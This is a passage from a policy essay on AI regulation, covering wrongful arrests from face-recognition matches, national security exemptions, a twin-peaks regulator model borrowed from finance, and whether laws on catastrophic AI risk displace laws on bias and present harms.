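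The four cases below led to lawsuits. Most of the details are allegations and come from those two articles, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* and *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In all four cases, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution already required probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person had committed a crime.

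| Person arrested | Evidence that police ignored or didn't look for | Police policy on face matches |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Nevada, 2023 | He was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the suspect's | None in Reno |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was said to be a regular customer of the restaurant where the crime happened | Not described in the report of the lawsuit |
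| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | He was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent check | A match was only a lead |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Her travel and financial records placed her in Tennessee, and she had a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked | State policy barred officers from relying only on a match |

Lipps spent more than five months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in Fargo had her arrested after Clearview AI's software matched her to the photograph on a fake identity card. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges, she had lost her home and her car.

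A simple calculation shows why a match needs corroboration. Suppose a database holds 30 million photographs, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. These are illustrative figures, but Florida's police system did hold tens of millions of images. One search would produce about:

30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 30 false matches

Even if the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of 31 candidates. An officer who then compares the photographs by eye learns little, because the software picked all 31 for their resemblance to the suspect. The officer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a bank record or a witness who knows the suspect.

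In November 2026, according to ID Tech, federal judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling lets Osorio's case continue but doesn't establish that the detective is liable.

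None of these four arrests depended on a national security exemption, so narrower exemptions would not have prevented them. The constitutional rule applied to all four, and at least two places also had a written policy against relying on a match alone. A duty to record every face search and disclose it to the judge and the defence might have prevented the arrests, because Lipps alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification without revealing that nobody had verified it.

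EU law would have applied earlier in the Lipps case. The AI Act bans systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. The ban has no exception for police and also applies to the supplier, so a rule for developers can prevent this harm when lawmakers write it for the relevant product.

### Governments' reasons and their critics

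Governments defend the exemptions partly on legal grounds. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives this as a reason for the AI Act's exclusion. It adds that international law already governs defence. The Council of Europe has even less choice over defence, which its statute places outside its powers.

The treaty argument doesn't explain the full breadth of the AI Act's exclusion. If the Court of Justice is right, EU law could have covered private companies that supply intelligence agencies. Lawmakers can regulate less than the treaties allow, so the exclusion may still be lawful, but in that case it was a political decision.

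Governments also need secrecy and speed. If police published the location and blind spots of every camera system, suspects could avoid the cameras, and officers looking for a kidnapped child can't wait a week for a court's permission. These are good reasons to keep some details confidential and to let agencies get permission afterwards in an emergency, but they don't justify keeping the records from every independent reviewer once the work is done.

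Civil-society groups objected to the exclusion well before the Act passed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that a draft didn't make clear whether it covered systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell for military use, or whether military purposes included peacekeeping. The final text excludes such company-developed systems.

The main worry now is that governments will stretch national security to cover border control and ordinary policing. EU countries have no common definition of the term. The Court of Justice distinguishes a serious, present or foreseeable threat to the state from a general and permanent risk to public security, but Vogiatzoglou finds the distinction hard to apply. A terrorist threat can be either, and a supplier can't know in advance which kind its software will be used against. She cites the scandal over Pegasus,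 spyware that governments used against journalists and opposition politicians, as a bad precedent for broad claims of national security.

### Military uses and the shared interest in narrower exemptions

The same exemptions exclude some of the AI uses that most worry people concerned about catastrophe. The Council of Europe's convention doesn't cover a system that advises generals on nuclear launches, because that is a matter of national defence. The AI Act doesn't cover a system that an army uses only for cyberattacks, however capable it is. The American state laws exclude lawful federal activity, so they leave out military operations too.

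In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security work that addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully by ethnicity or sex. It also barred them from taking humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The framework was executive policy, so a later president can change it without Congress.

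Advocates of red lines have a strong reason to press for narrower exemptions. Governments are the main actors in mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes among its examples. A prohibition that holds under any circumstances also leaves no obvious room for a national security exemption. But the Call doesn't ask governments to remove existing exemptions. Rights groups, including ECNL and the European Disability Forum, made the criticism of the AI Act's exclusion that Vogiatzoglou describes. Opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly sought a separate treaty. In 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to conclude one by 2026.

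A joint campaign to narrow the exemptions would face two difficulties. Narrower exemptions could discourage governments from joining the convention, which has only one ratification even with broad exemptions. The two groups also need different parts of the exemptions narrowed. Tighter rules on police face searches would not restrict military AI, and the Council of Europe can't regulate defence without exceeding its statute.

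Both groups could more easily support independent oversight of exempt systems. A law could require a named official to record each use of an exemption, with a reason and an end date, and give inspectors with security clearance the right to examine the system. Inspecting a face-recognition database takes different technical skills from inspecting a military hacking tool, but both require clearance and a legal right of access, which are hard to get from a government that has excluded the whole activity from the law.

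### Checking a ban on mass surveillance

Any ban on mass surveillance would have to distinguish scanning everyone who passes a camera from searching for one suspect. Someone would also have to check whether governments obeyed the ban. If it exempted national security, a government could declare its camera network a national security matter and refuse to let anyone inspect it.

Monitoring large data centres, which might reveal a dangerous training run, wouldn't reveal face searches. Face-recognition software typically turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and compares the lists. With one multiplication and one addition for each number, searching 30 million stored faces takes about:

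30,000,000 faces × 512 numbers × 2 operations = 3 × 10^10 operations

An ordinary laptop could do this in less than a second. An inspector can learn almost nothing from the amount of computing power, so they must look at records of how an agency uses its system.

Suppose the software automatically logs every search with its case number and authorisation. An inspector could then check a random sample of 500 entries without having to publish any suspect's name. If 1 percent of all searches lacked a valid authorisation, the sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the log is complete, so the agency shouldn't be able to edit it, and a court or another independent body should hold a copy.

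Britain already allows independent inspection of secret work. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the approval of surveillance warrants, inspects the intelligence agencies and publishes an annual report with the sensitive parts removed. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system for intercepting communications in bulk, though used for national security, violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception.

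International verification is much harder. Few governments would let foreign inspectors read their intelligence services' search logs, so other countries would have to trust each state's own inspectors. That might work between democracies with independent courts, but not where the government controls the inspectors. In those countries, outsiders would depend on contracts for surveillance cameras, leaked documents and accounts from people who have fled. Such evidence can reveal a large surveillance network but can't prove that a government has shut one down.

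## One regulator or two: the twin-peaks model from finance

Incident reports, audits and inspections reduce harm only if an agency acts on the findings. A government worried about both engineered pandemics and biased hiring has to decide whether one agency should handle them. Governments have argued about a similar choice in finance since the 1990s, because a bank can harm people either by collapsing or by selling them ruinous products.

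Under the twin-peaks model, one authority tries to keep financial firms sound so that their failures don't bring down the financial system (prudential regulation). A second requires firms to treat their customers fairly (conduct regulation). Both can supervise the same bank.

### Taylor's case for two regulators

In the early 1990s, different British bodies supervised banks, insurers and securities firms. Michael Taylor, a specialist in financial regulation, argued in 1995 that this division no longer suited an industry in which one group might own all three kinds of firm. He proposed a Financial Stability Commission and a Consumer Protection Commission, each of which would supervise every firm relevant to its goal, whatever the firm's legal form. He returned to the plan in *Redrawing the regulatory map* (1997).

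Taylor also wanted to separate the two goals because they can conflict. Accountancy Age gives the example of an investor who wants her money back from a struggling bank, even though its collapse might endanger the whole system. Godwin and Schmulow's *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks* quotes a British parliamentary committee on the opposite case, where keeping a bank open may protect its customers but closing it would be better for stability. A single agency with both goals can choose between them without anyone outside noticing.

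In 1997, Britain instead merged nine regulators into one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Clive Briault, an FSA official, argued that both kinds of supervisors examine the same managers and internal controls, so two agencies would duplicate each other's work. He also argued that a single regulator could make better use of scarce specialists, such as people who can check a bank's risk models. This second argument is stronger for AI, because few engineers can test an advanced model and AI companies can pay them much more than governments do.

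The parliamentary timetable may have influenced the decision more than either argument did. In a 2009 essay in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, Taylor reports that the new government had time for only one major finance bill that year. It needed the bill to make the Bank of England independent, and could also use it to move bank supervision elsewhere.

### Two regulators that neglected opposite goals

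The FSA contacted Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, many times about an initiative on treating customers fairly. But it put the bank in a category that called for only one major meeting about its financial soundness every three years. In September 2007 Northern Rock's customers rushed to withdraw their savings, and the FSA's review later found that work on risks such as a cash shortage had been "squeezed out".

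A House of Lords committee thought this was a predictable result of giving one agency both goals. Conduct regulation is politically sensitive and its results are easy to measure, whereas prudential supervision happens in private and attracts little attention until a bank fails. Taylor used the case to dispute Briault's claim that the two kinds of supervision overlap heavily, since the many reviews of how Northern Rock treated its customers had not revealed its dangerous business strategy.

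American regulators made the opposite mistake. Before 2010 several federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, but most of them were mainly responsible for keeping banks sound. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008, after the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) had collapsed. In 2004 the regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory lending. The loans were profitable, so the lenders looked healthy for several years.

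In 2010 Congress moved most of these powers to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its supporters argued that bank regulators would always treat consumer protection as secondary.

Godwin and Schmulow describe the subprime mortgage business as consumer abuse on a scale that helped to cause a financial crisis. People who want common ground on AI could cite this as a case in which protecting individuals would also have prevented a catastrophe. The comparison is limited because the bad mortgages that hurt borrowers also brought down banks, whereas unfair hiring scores would not cause a pandemic, though a million of them would be a serious injustice.

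### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency with several goals will tend to do badly on any that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals it can measure more easily. His example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber is easy to count, but it is much harder to measure how well a forest supports its animals, and logging can harm their habitat.

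This helps explain why Britain failed on financial stability while the United States failed on consumer protection. The FSA could count its customer initiatives but had no simple measure of a crisis it had prevented. American bank regulators could track capital and profits but had no comparable figure for fair treatment, and banning profitable loans would have made the figures they did track look worse.

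It's less clear which goal an AI agency would neglect. Under Biber's theory, it might pay too much attention to bias, because an impact ratio measures bias in hiring, while nobody can count the pandemics that a safety test prevented. But the agency would get impact ratios only if employers handed over their hiring data, whereas its own engineers could score each newly released model for dangerous capabilities. Biber also thinks an agency's history and its staff's professional background affect which goals it takes seriously, and an agency full of security researchers would probably prefer security work.

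Splitting the agency is only one of the remedies Biber considers, and often it isn't feasible because the goals are too closely connected. A legislature can instead let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, which Biber calls the "agency as lobbyist", or let it make binding decisions, which he calls the "agency as regulator". Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their actions don't drive a species to extinction. The binding version is more effective but leads to more lawsuits and delay.

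### How separate regulators have performed

Australia was the first country to adopt twin peaks, after an official inquiry reported in 1997. The Netherlands followed in 2002, Britain replaced the FSA with two authorities in 2013, and South Africa made the change in 2018. Godwin and Schmulow also list Belgium and New Zealand.

Australia's experience is the strongest evidence that having a separate conduct regulator isn't enough. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had filled that role for about 20 years when a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne examined the financial industry. Banks and other firms had charged customers for financial advice they never gave, including some customers who were dead. Hayne found that ASIC rarely took companies to court and often negotiated with them instead.

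Another agency was responsible for bank soundness, so a conflict with that goal can't explain this. ASIC may have been too close to the companies it supervised. It also ran the national company register and policed the stock market, so even a separate conduct regulator had several goals. Hayne still recommended in 2019 that Australia keep its two peaks. He wanted ASIC to start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, and he wanted a new body to assess both regulators.

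A government that dislikes consumer protection can attack a separate agency without putting bank supervision at risk. The CFPB had, by its own count, obtained roughly $20 billion for consumers by early 2025, but that February its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work. If the same staff did both jobs, it would be harder to shut down just one of them, though easier to neglect it quietly.

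Taylor himself concluded in a later set of slides that no structure prevents financial crises, and that an agency's mandate, powers, resources and independence arguably matter more. This also matters for proposals to create two AI regulators, because a separate civil rights agency with a clear mandate but no engineers couldn't test AI systems.

### Coordination between the two peaks

A company under two regulators may receive contradictory instructions, and each regulator may assume that the other is handling a problem. In 2013 about 2,000 British firms had both a prudential regulator and a conduct regulator. Godwin and Schmulow describe two legal powers that address these problems. The Treasury can decide by order which regulator is responsible for a particular matter. The Bank of England, as prudential regulator, can stop the conduct regulator from taking an action likely to threaten the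 stability of the financial system.

The conduct regulator has no such veto over the Bank, even when the Bank acts against customers' interests. American law has a similar asymmetry, since a council of financial regulators can set aside a CFPB rule that would endanger the banking system. If a legislature copied this arrangement for AI, the agency responsible for catastrophic risk could overrule the one responsible for discrimination, and human-rights groups would have good reason to oppose it.

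Informal cooperation has a poor record. Taylor reports in a Connecticut Insurance Law Journal essay that when the FSA took over bank supervision from the Bank of England, officials relied largely on friendships between former colleagues to keep the two institutions in touch. That worked until those people retired or moved on. A written agreement set up a joint crisis committee, but the committee rarely met before Northern Rock failed.

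The Bank also had no power to collect information directly from individual banks, because the government wanted to avoid duplication. Taylor thought this was a mistake and that some overlap between regulators is unavoidable. A second agency can do little to check the first if it sees only the information the first chooses to share.

### Where today's AI bodies fit

Most of the main jurisdictions already have one body for the dangers of advanced models and several others that protect people's rights, though none has designed its AI regulators on the twin-peaks model.

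| Place | Body for advanced models | Bodies for people's rights |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services, with enforcement by the Attorney General | Civil Rights Department; Privacy Protection Agency |
| New York | New office under the RAISE Act | State and city human rights agencies; the city department that enforces Local Law 144 |
| European Union | AI Office | National authorities for high-risk systems; equality and data protection bodies |
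| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, which has no power to regulate | Equality and Human Rights Commission; Information Commissioner |

Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have stated that employers can be liable for discrimination through automated tools, and have required them to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy agency has written rules that, from 2027, require many businesses using automated systems for important decisions, including hiring, to notify people and explain the system's role. Neither set of rules has a compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to acquire any expertise in discrimination.

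Governor Hochul placed New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises both the soundness of banks and insurers and their treatment of customers. In 2024 the department told insurers to check that their AI systems didn't discriminate unfairly. An official who received a worrying report about a frontier model could therefore consult colleagues who know something about biased software. But the department has no authority over an ordinary employer's hiring, so it would still have to share that expertise with another agency.

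The EU divides AI supervision by product. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them. This looks more like the arrangement Taylor wanted twin peaks to replace, in which a firm's regulator depended on whether it was a bank or an insurer. He complained that products no longer fit those categories, and a chatbot that also screens job applicants raises the same problem. Under twin peaks, a rights authority could investigate the model's developer directly instead of requesting information through the AI Office.

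Britain shows what can happen when one body starts with both goals. When the government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. They made this choice openly, unlike the gradual neglect that Biber describes. They could defend it by pointing out that other bodies deal with discrimination. In 2024, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, after finding that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.

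Those other bodies have much less money for the work, though. The institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, while the equality commission had about £17 million to cover equality law across the economy.

The US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also narrowed its work. Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that CAISI's evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that it has no power to make companies report incidents.

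### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have worked out a twin-peaks system for AI in detail. Mehta's July 2026 proposal comes closest on the stability side. It borrows from Basel III, a set of banking rules that require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk and place extra requirements on banks whose failure would threaten the wider financial system.

Mehta proposes that AI companies strengthen their safeguards as their models become more dangerous, for example by isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools or paying for more independent audits. Companies whose failure would do the most damage would face stricter requirements. A government clearinghouse would collect reports from all the companies and look for shared problems, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of several companies' agents. The system would start as a voluntary pilot.

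One of the proposal's three risk measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely used systems. Take two models that each used 2 × 10^26 operations in training. The first is a research agent with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, and the second rates job applicants for thousands of employers, with an autonomy of 0.02 and a reach of 0.6. These scores are invented, but they give:

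2 × 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.6 × 10^25 for the research agent

2 × 10^26 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 2.4 × 10^24 for the hiring model

The hiring model reaches six times as many systems and people but gets less than a sixth of the score, because it has so little autonomy. That is reasonable for a measure of catastrophic risk, but a regulator relying on it would give the hiring model little attention. Mehta's plan covers only models that laboratories use internally, so it would exclude the hiring model anyway, and there is no second authority to protect the applicants.

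Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, describes something closer to the twin-peaks model. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, he said that an earlier bill would have created one regulator for a broad range of AI risks. He now expects several bodies to share the work, and said an online-harms regulator could oversee the AI products people use in their daily lives. He thought emergencies involved very different risks and should be "treated as fundamentally different", like systemic risks to the health or financial system.

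His consumer regulator would serve a teenager who talks to a chatbot better than it would serve a benefits claimant assessed by a fraud model, because the model's customer is the benefits agency. Conduct regulation in finance has the same limitation, since it mostly protects firms' customers. An AI conduct authority would have to protect people who never bought or used an AI product, so equality and data protection agencies are a better starting point than a consumer bureau.

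### A biased model inside thousands of hiring tools

Suppose a general-purpose model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and software companies have built thousands of hiring tools on it. Each rejection is a conduct problem, but the effect on an applicant is much worse because all the tools share the same fault.

Say that a tool wrongly rejects 20 percent of the qualified applicants in the affected group, and that one of them applies for ten jobs. If ten unrelated tools made their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten would reject her is:

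0.2^10 = about 1 in 10 million

If all ten tools rely on the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is 20 percent. Real tools would fall in between, because employers use different instructions and cut-off scores. Still, a shared model can shut someone out of most jobs in her field, even if no single employer's error rate looks alarming. A regulator that examines one employer at a time could miss this. Mehta's clearinghouse is designed to find similar correlated failures, but not this one.

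The conduct authority should lead. The people harmed are applicants, the law at issue is equality law, and the remedy includes finding those applicants and reconsidering them. An agency that works on pathogens and cyberattacks has no experience with any of this, but it should have a duty to help because it has access to the model and engineers who can test how the model responds to different names. The conduct authority would collect results from the software companies and order them and the employers to stop or correct the rejections.

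The hardest decision is whether to order the developer to retrain its model. Retraining could weaken the safeguards that stop the model from helping people make weapons, so the safety authority needs time to test the new version. Allowing it a short delay, with published reasons, would provide that time without letting it block the remedy altogether, as the British veto would. The safety authority should take over only if the bias turns out to be a sign of another problem, such as an attacker tampering with the training data.

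Which regulator would handle the case currently depends on where the applicant lives. In California, the Civil Rights Department would lead by default, since a biased rating isn't a critical safety incident. It could pursue the employers, and perhaps the software companies as their agents, but the model's developer is one step further removed from the hiring decision. In the EU, national authorities could deal with the hiring tools once the postponed rules apply, while the AI Office would have to decide whether the bias counts as a systemic risk before using the systemic-risk rules against the developer.

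Britain has the engineers, the equality commission and the data protection regulator it would need, but the engineers work for an institute that has set bias aside. Parliament could fix much of this by giving the equality commission the right to order tests from the institute and the money to pay for them. This would not require creating a new regulator or merging the existing ones.

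## Whether catastrophe laws help or displace laws on present harms

When British ministers took bias out of the AI Security Institute's work, a focus on another kind of danger replaced attention to bias within one organisation. Critics fear that the same happens across politics, because warnings of catastrophe use up public concern, campaigners' energy and legislators' time.

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that concern about catastrophe helps efforts to regulate present harms. They say it brings attention and money to AI regulation, and wins support from people who wouldn't normally worry about discrimination or privacy. They say laws on present harms also make catastrophe laws easier to pass, because legislators can amend an existing law more easily than they can write a new one. Their argument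 assumes broad laws that cover both kinds of harm, but the American frontier laws are narrow.

Even if warnings of catastrophe do not change public opinion, they could still affect which groups work together or which bills pass, so the evidence on each needs to be assessed separately.

### Public attention

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

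One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

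Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

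One contrary result came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or how legislators and funders behave. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, but a foundation that moves $3 million from research on welfare fraud models to biosecurity has that much less for welfare, even if its staff are as worried about welfare as before. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)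 also notes that the findings leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk also have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigns on these topics could help families harmed by chatbots more than benefits claimants, because the topics don't include discrimination by public agencies.

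### Who supports which bills

California's records provide the clearest evidence on coalitions. More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, as well as the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and a council of iron workers. Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media, which mostly campaign on present harms, also registered support. The list did not include the American Civil Liberties Union or the NAACP, two of the best-known US civil rights organisations. Their absence doesn't mean they opposed the bill, but the bill ignored discrimination, so they had little reason to spend time on it.

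Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the labour federation also backed SB 7, a 2025 bill on employers' use of automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 7 and opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Some legislators worked on both agendas. Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 7 and SB 813, on AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that approved SB 53, wrote AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas like employment and healthcare. TechEquity supported that bill too, but the legislature put it on hold in September 2025.

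It is less clear whether AI safety groups supported workplace bills in return. The press reports on SB 7 and its successor name unions as supporters but no AI safety group. This is weak evidence, because reporters rarely list every supporter, but it is consistent with unions helping with catastrophe bills more often than safety groups help with workplace bills.

The evidence for a lasting coalition comes mostly from California and is thinner in the other two states with frontier laws. Parents' groups campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, and one of them, ParentsTogether Action, which had also supported SB 53, helped organise a letter asking Governor Hochul to sign it without changes. The National Law Review reports that both AI safety advocates and industry supported Illinois's SB 315, but its report mentions no labour or civil rights groups.

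The two camps have also raised concerns about the same draft bill in Washington, though agreeing on a replacement would be harder. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed suspending some state AI laws for three years. The national labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen questioned the plan, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

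### What legislatures did from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Laws on advanced models | Laws on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | Colorado enacts its AI Act |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Colorado postpones its act from February to June 2026 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |
| October 2025 | | Newsom vetoes SB 7; California's civil rights rules on automated hiring tools begin |
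| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | |
| May 2026 | | Colorado replaces its act before it takes effect |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | The EU postpones high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | |
| September 2026 | | California enacts SB 947, which limits firing by AI |

The middle column mostly shows progress and the right-hand column mostly shows retreat, as the displacement theory predicts, but the details support the theory less well.

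Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after he signed SB 53. According to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025), he agreed that employers could misuse automated tools, but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected that any business using even harmless software would have to notify its workers. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked first. None of these objections concerned catastrophic risk, and he signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, around the same time.

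SB 947, the successor to SB 7, takes effect in July 2027. If an employer relies mainly on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel records. If they can't, the employer can't use the output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that SB 7 had also covered hiring and promotion, and independent contractors as well as employees. SB 947 therefore requires a human check when an employer relies mainly on software to dismiss a warehouse worker, but not when it rejects a job applicant.

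SB 53 had a similar history. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then a year later signed SB 53, a weaker bill on the same subject. He rejected an ambitious bill and accepted a modest one on both catastrophic risk and workplace protections, which suggests that concern about catastrophe did not displace those protections.

Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and run programmes to manage the risk of discrimination. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements and takes effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), the new law requires companies to tell people before using an automated system in an important decision. If someone loses a benefit or a job opportunity, the company must give them a plain explanation within 30 days, and they can ask for a review by a trained person with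 authority to overrule the system.

These rights would have helped people accused of fraud by Michigan's faulty detection system, many of whom never saw the accusations. They protect less well against bias, because each explanation could look reasonable on its own even if the decisions as a whole were biased. But Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* says that companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination to each other, and that some will probably keep testing their systems to avoid lawsuits. The new law also drops the old exemption for small businesses.

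Colorado had no frontier law that could have displaced its AI Act. Soon after Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he and industry said it went too far. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then sued over it. Mondaq also cites the EU's agreement to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems as a sign of wider worry about overregulation. But that agreement came in the same month as Colorado's new law, too late to explain why legislators started rewriting the old one.

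The EU case fits the displacement theory better, because the EU kept one part of a law on schedule and delayed another. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission let the duties for general-purpose models begin that August, then proposed in November to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, saying that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply.

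### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could undo much of this record at once by pre-empting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. It has not done so, but federal politicians have tried several methods since 2025, which differ in which state laws they would leave in force.

| Attempt | Status in early December 2026 | Would it spare state frontier laws? | Would it spare state laws on automated decisions? |
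|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | No | Only laws that also apply outside AI |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In force, but no court has struck down a state law as a result | Not if the administration considers them onerous | Same; the order criticises Colorado's act |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A request to Congress | Probably not | Only general laws, such as consumer protection |
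| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 2026 | Proposed, not final | Not its main target | Not where they conflict with federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | No House vote | Not in three areas | Yes, if they bind deployers |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Summary published, but no full text | Only if they are more protective | Probably, if they bind deployers |

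Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of these attempts. The executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In its proposal, the Federal Trade Commission names Colorado's act as the kind of law that federal rules might override. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

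The administration has opposed frontier laws too. In February 2026 it told a leading Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's HB 286, which used the same compute threshold as California's law. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

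The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier laws more than state laws on how employers or agencies use AI. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave rules for deployers alone. If a state required developers to test their models for bias against job applicants and publish the results, a developer could argue that this was a risk transparency duty and therefore void. The state could still regulate employers that use the model, but those employers can't retrain it.

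This is the most direct way in which a catastrophe law could displace one on present harms. The June draft that preceded the bill would have gone further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of the draft's co-author said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have improved reports about catastrophic risk, but journalists and regulators looking for the source of a model's bias would have lost those summaries.

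The risk has fallen since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. The revised bill would still need a way to compare laws that address different harms. A state law on bias testing protects people from discrimination but not from pathogens, so a court could struggle to decide whether it was "more protective" than a federal law on catastrophic risk.

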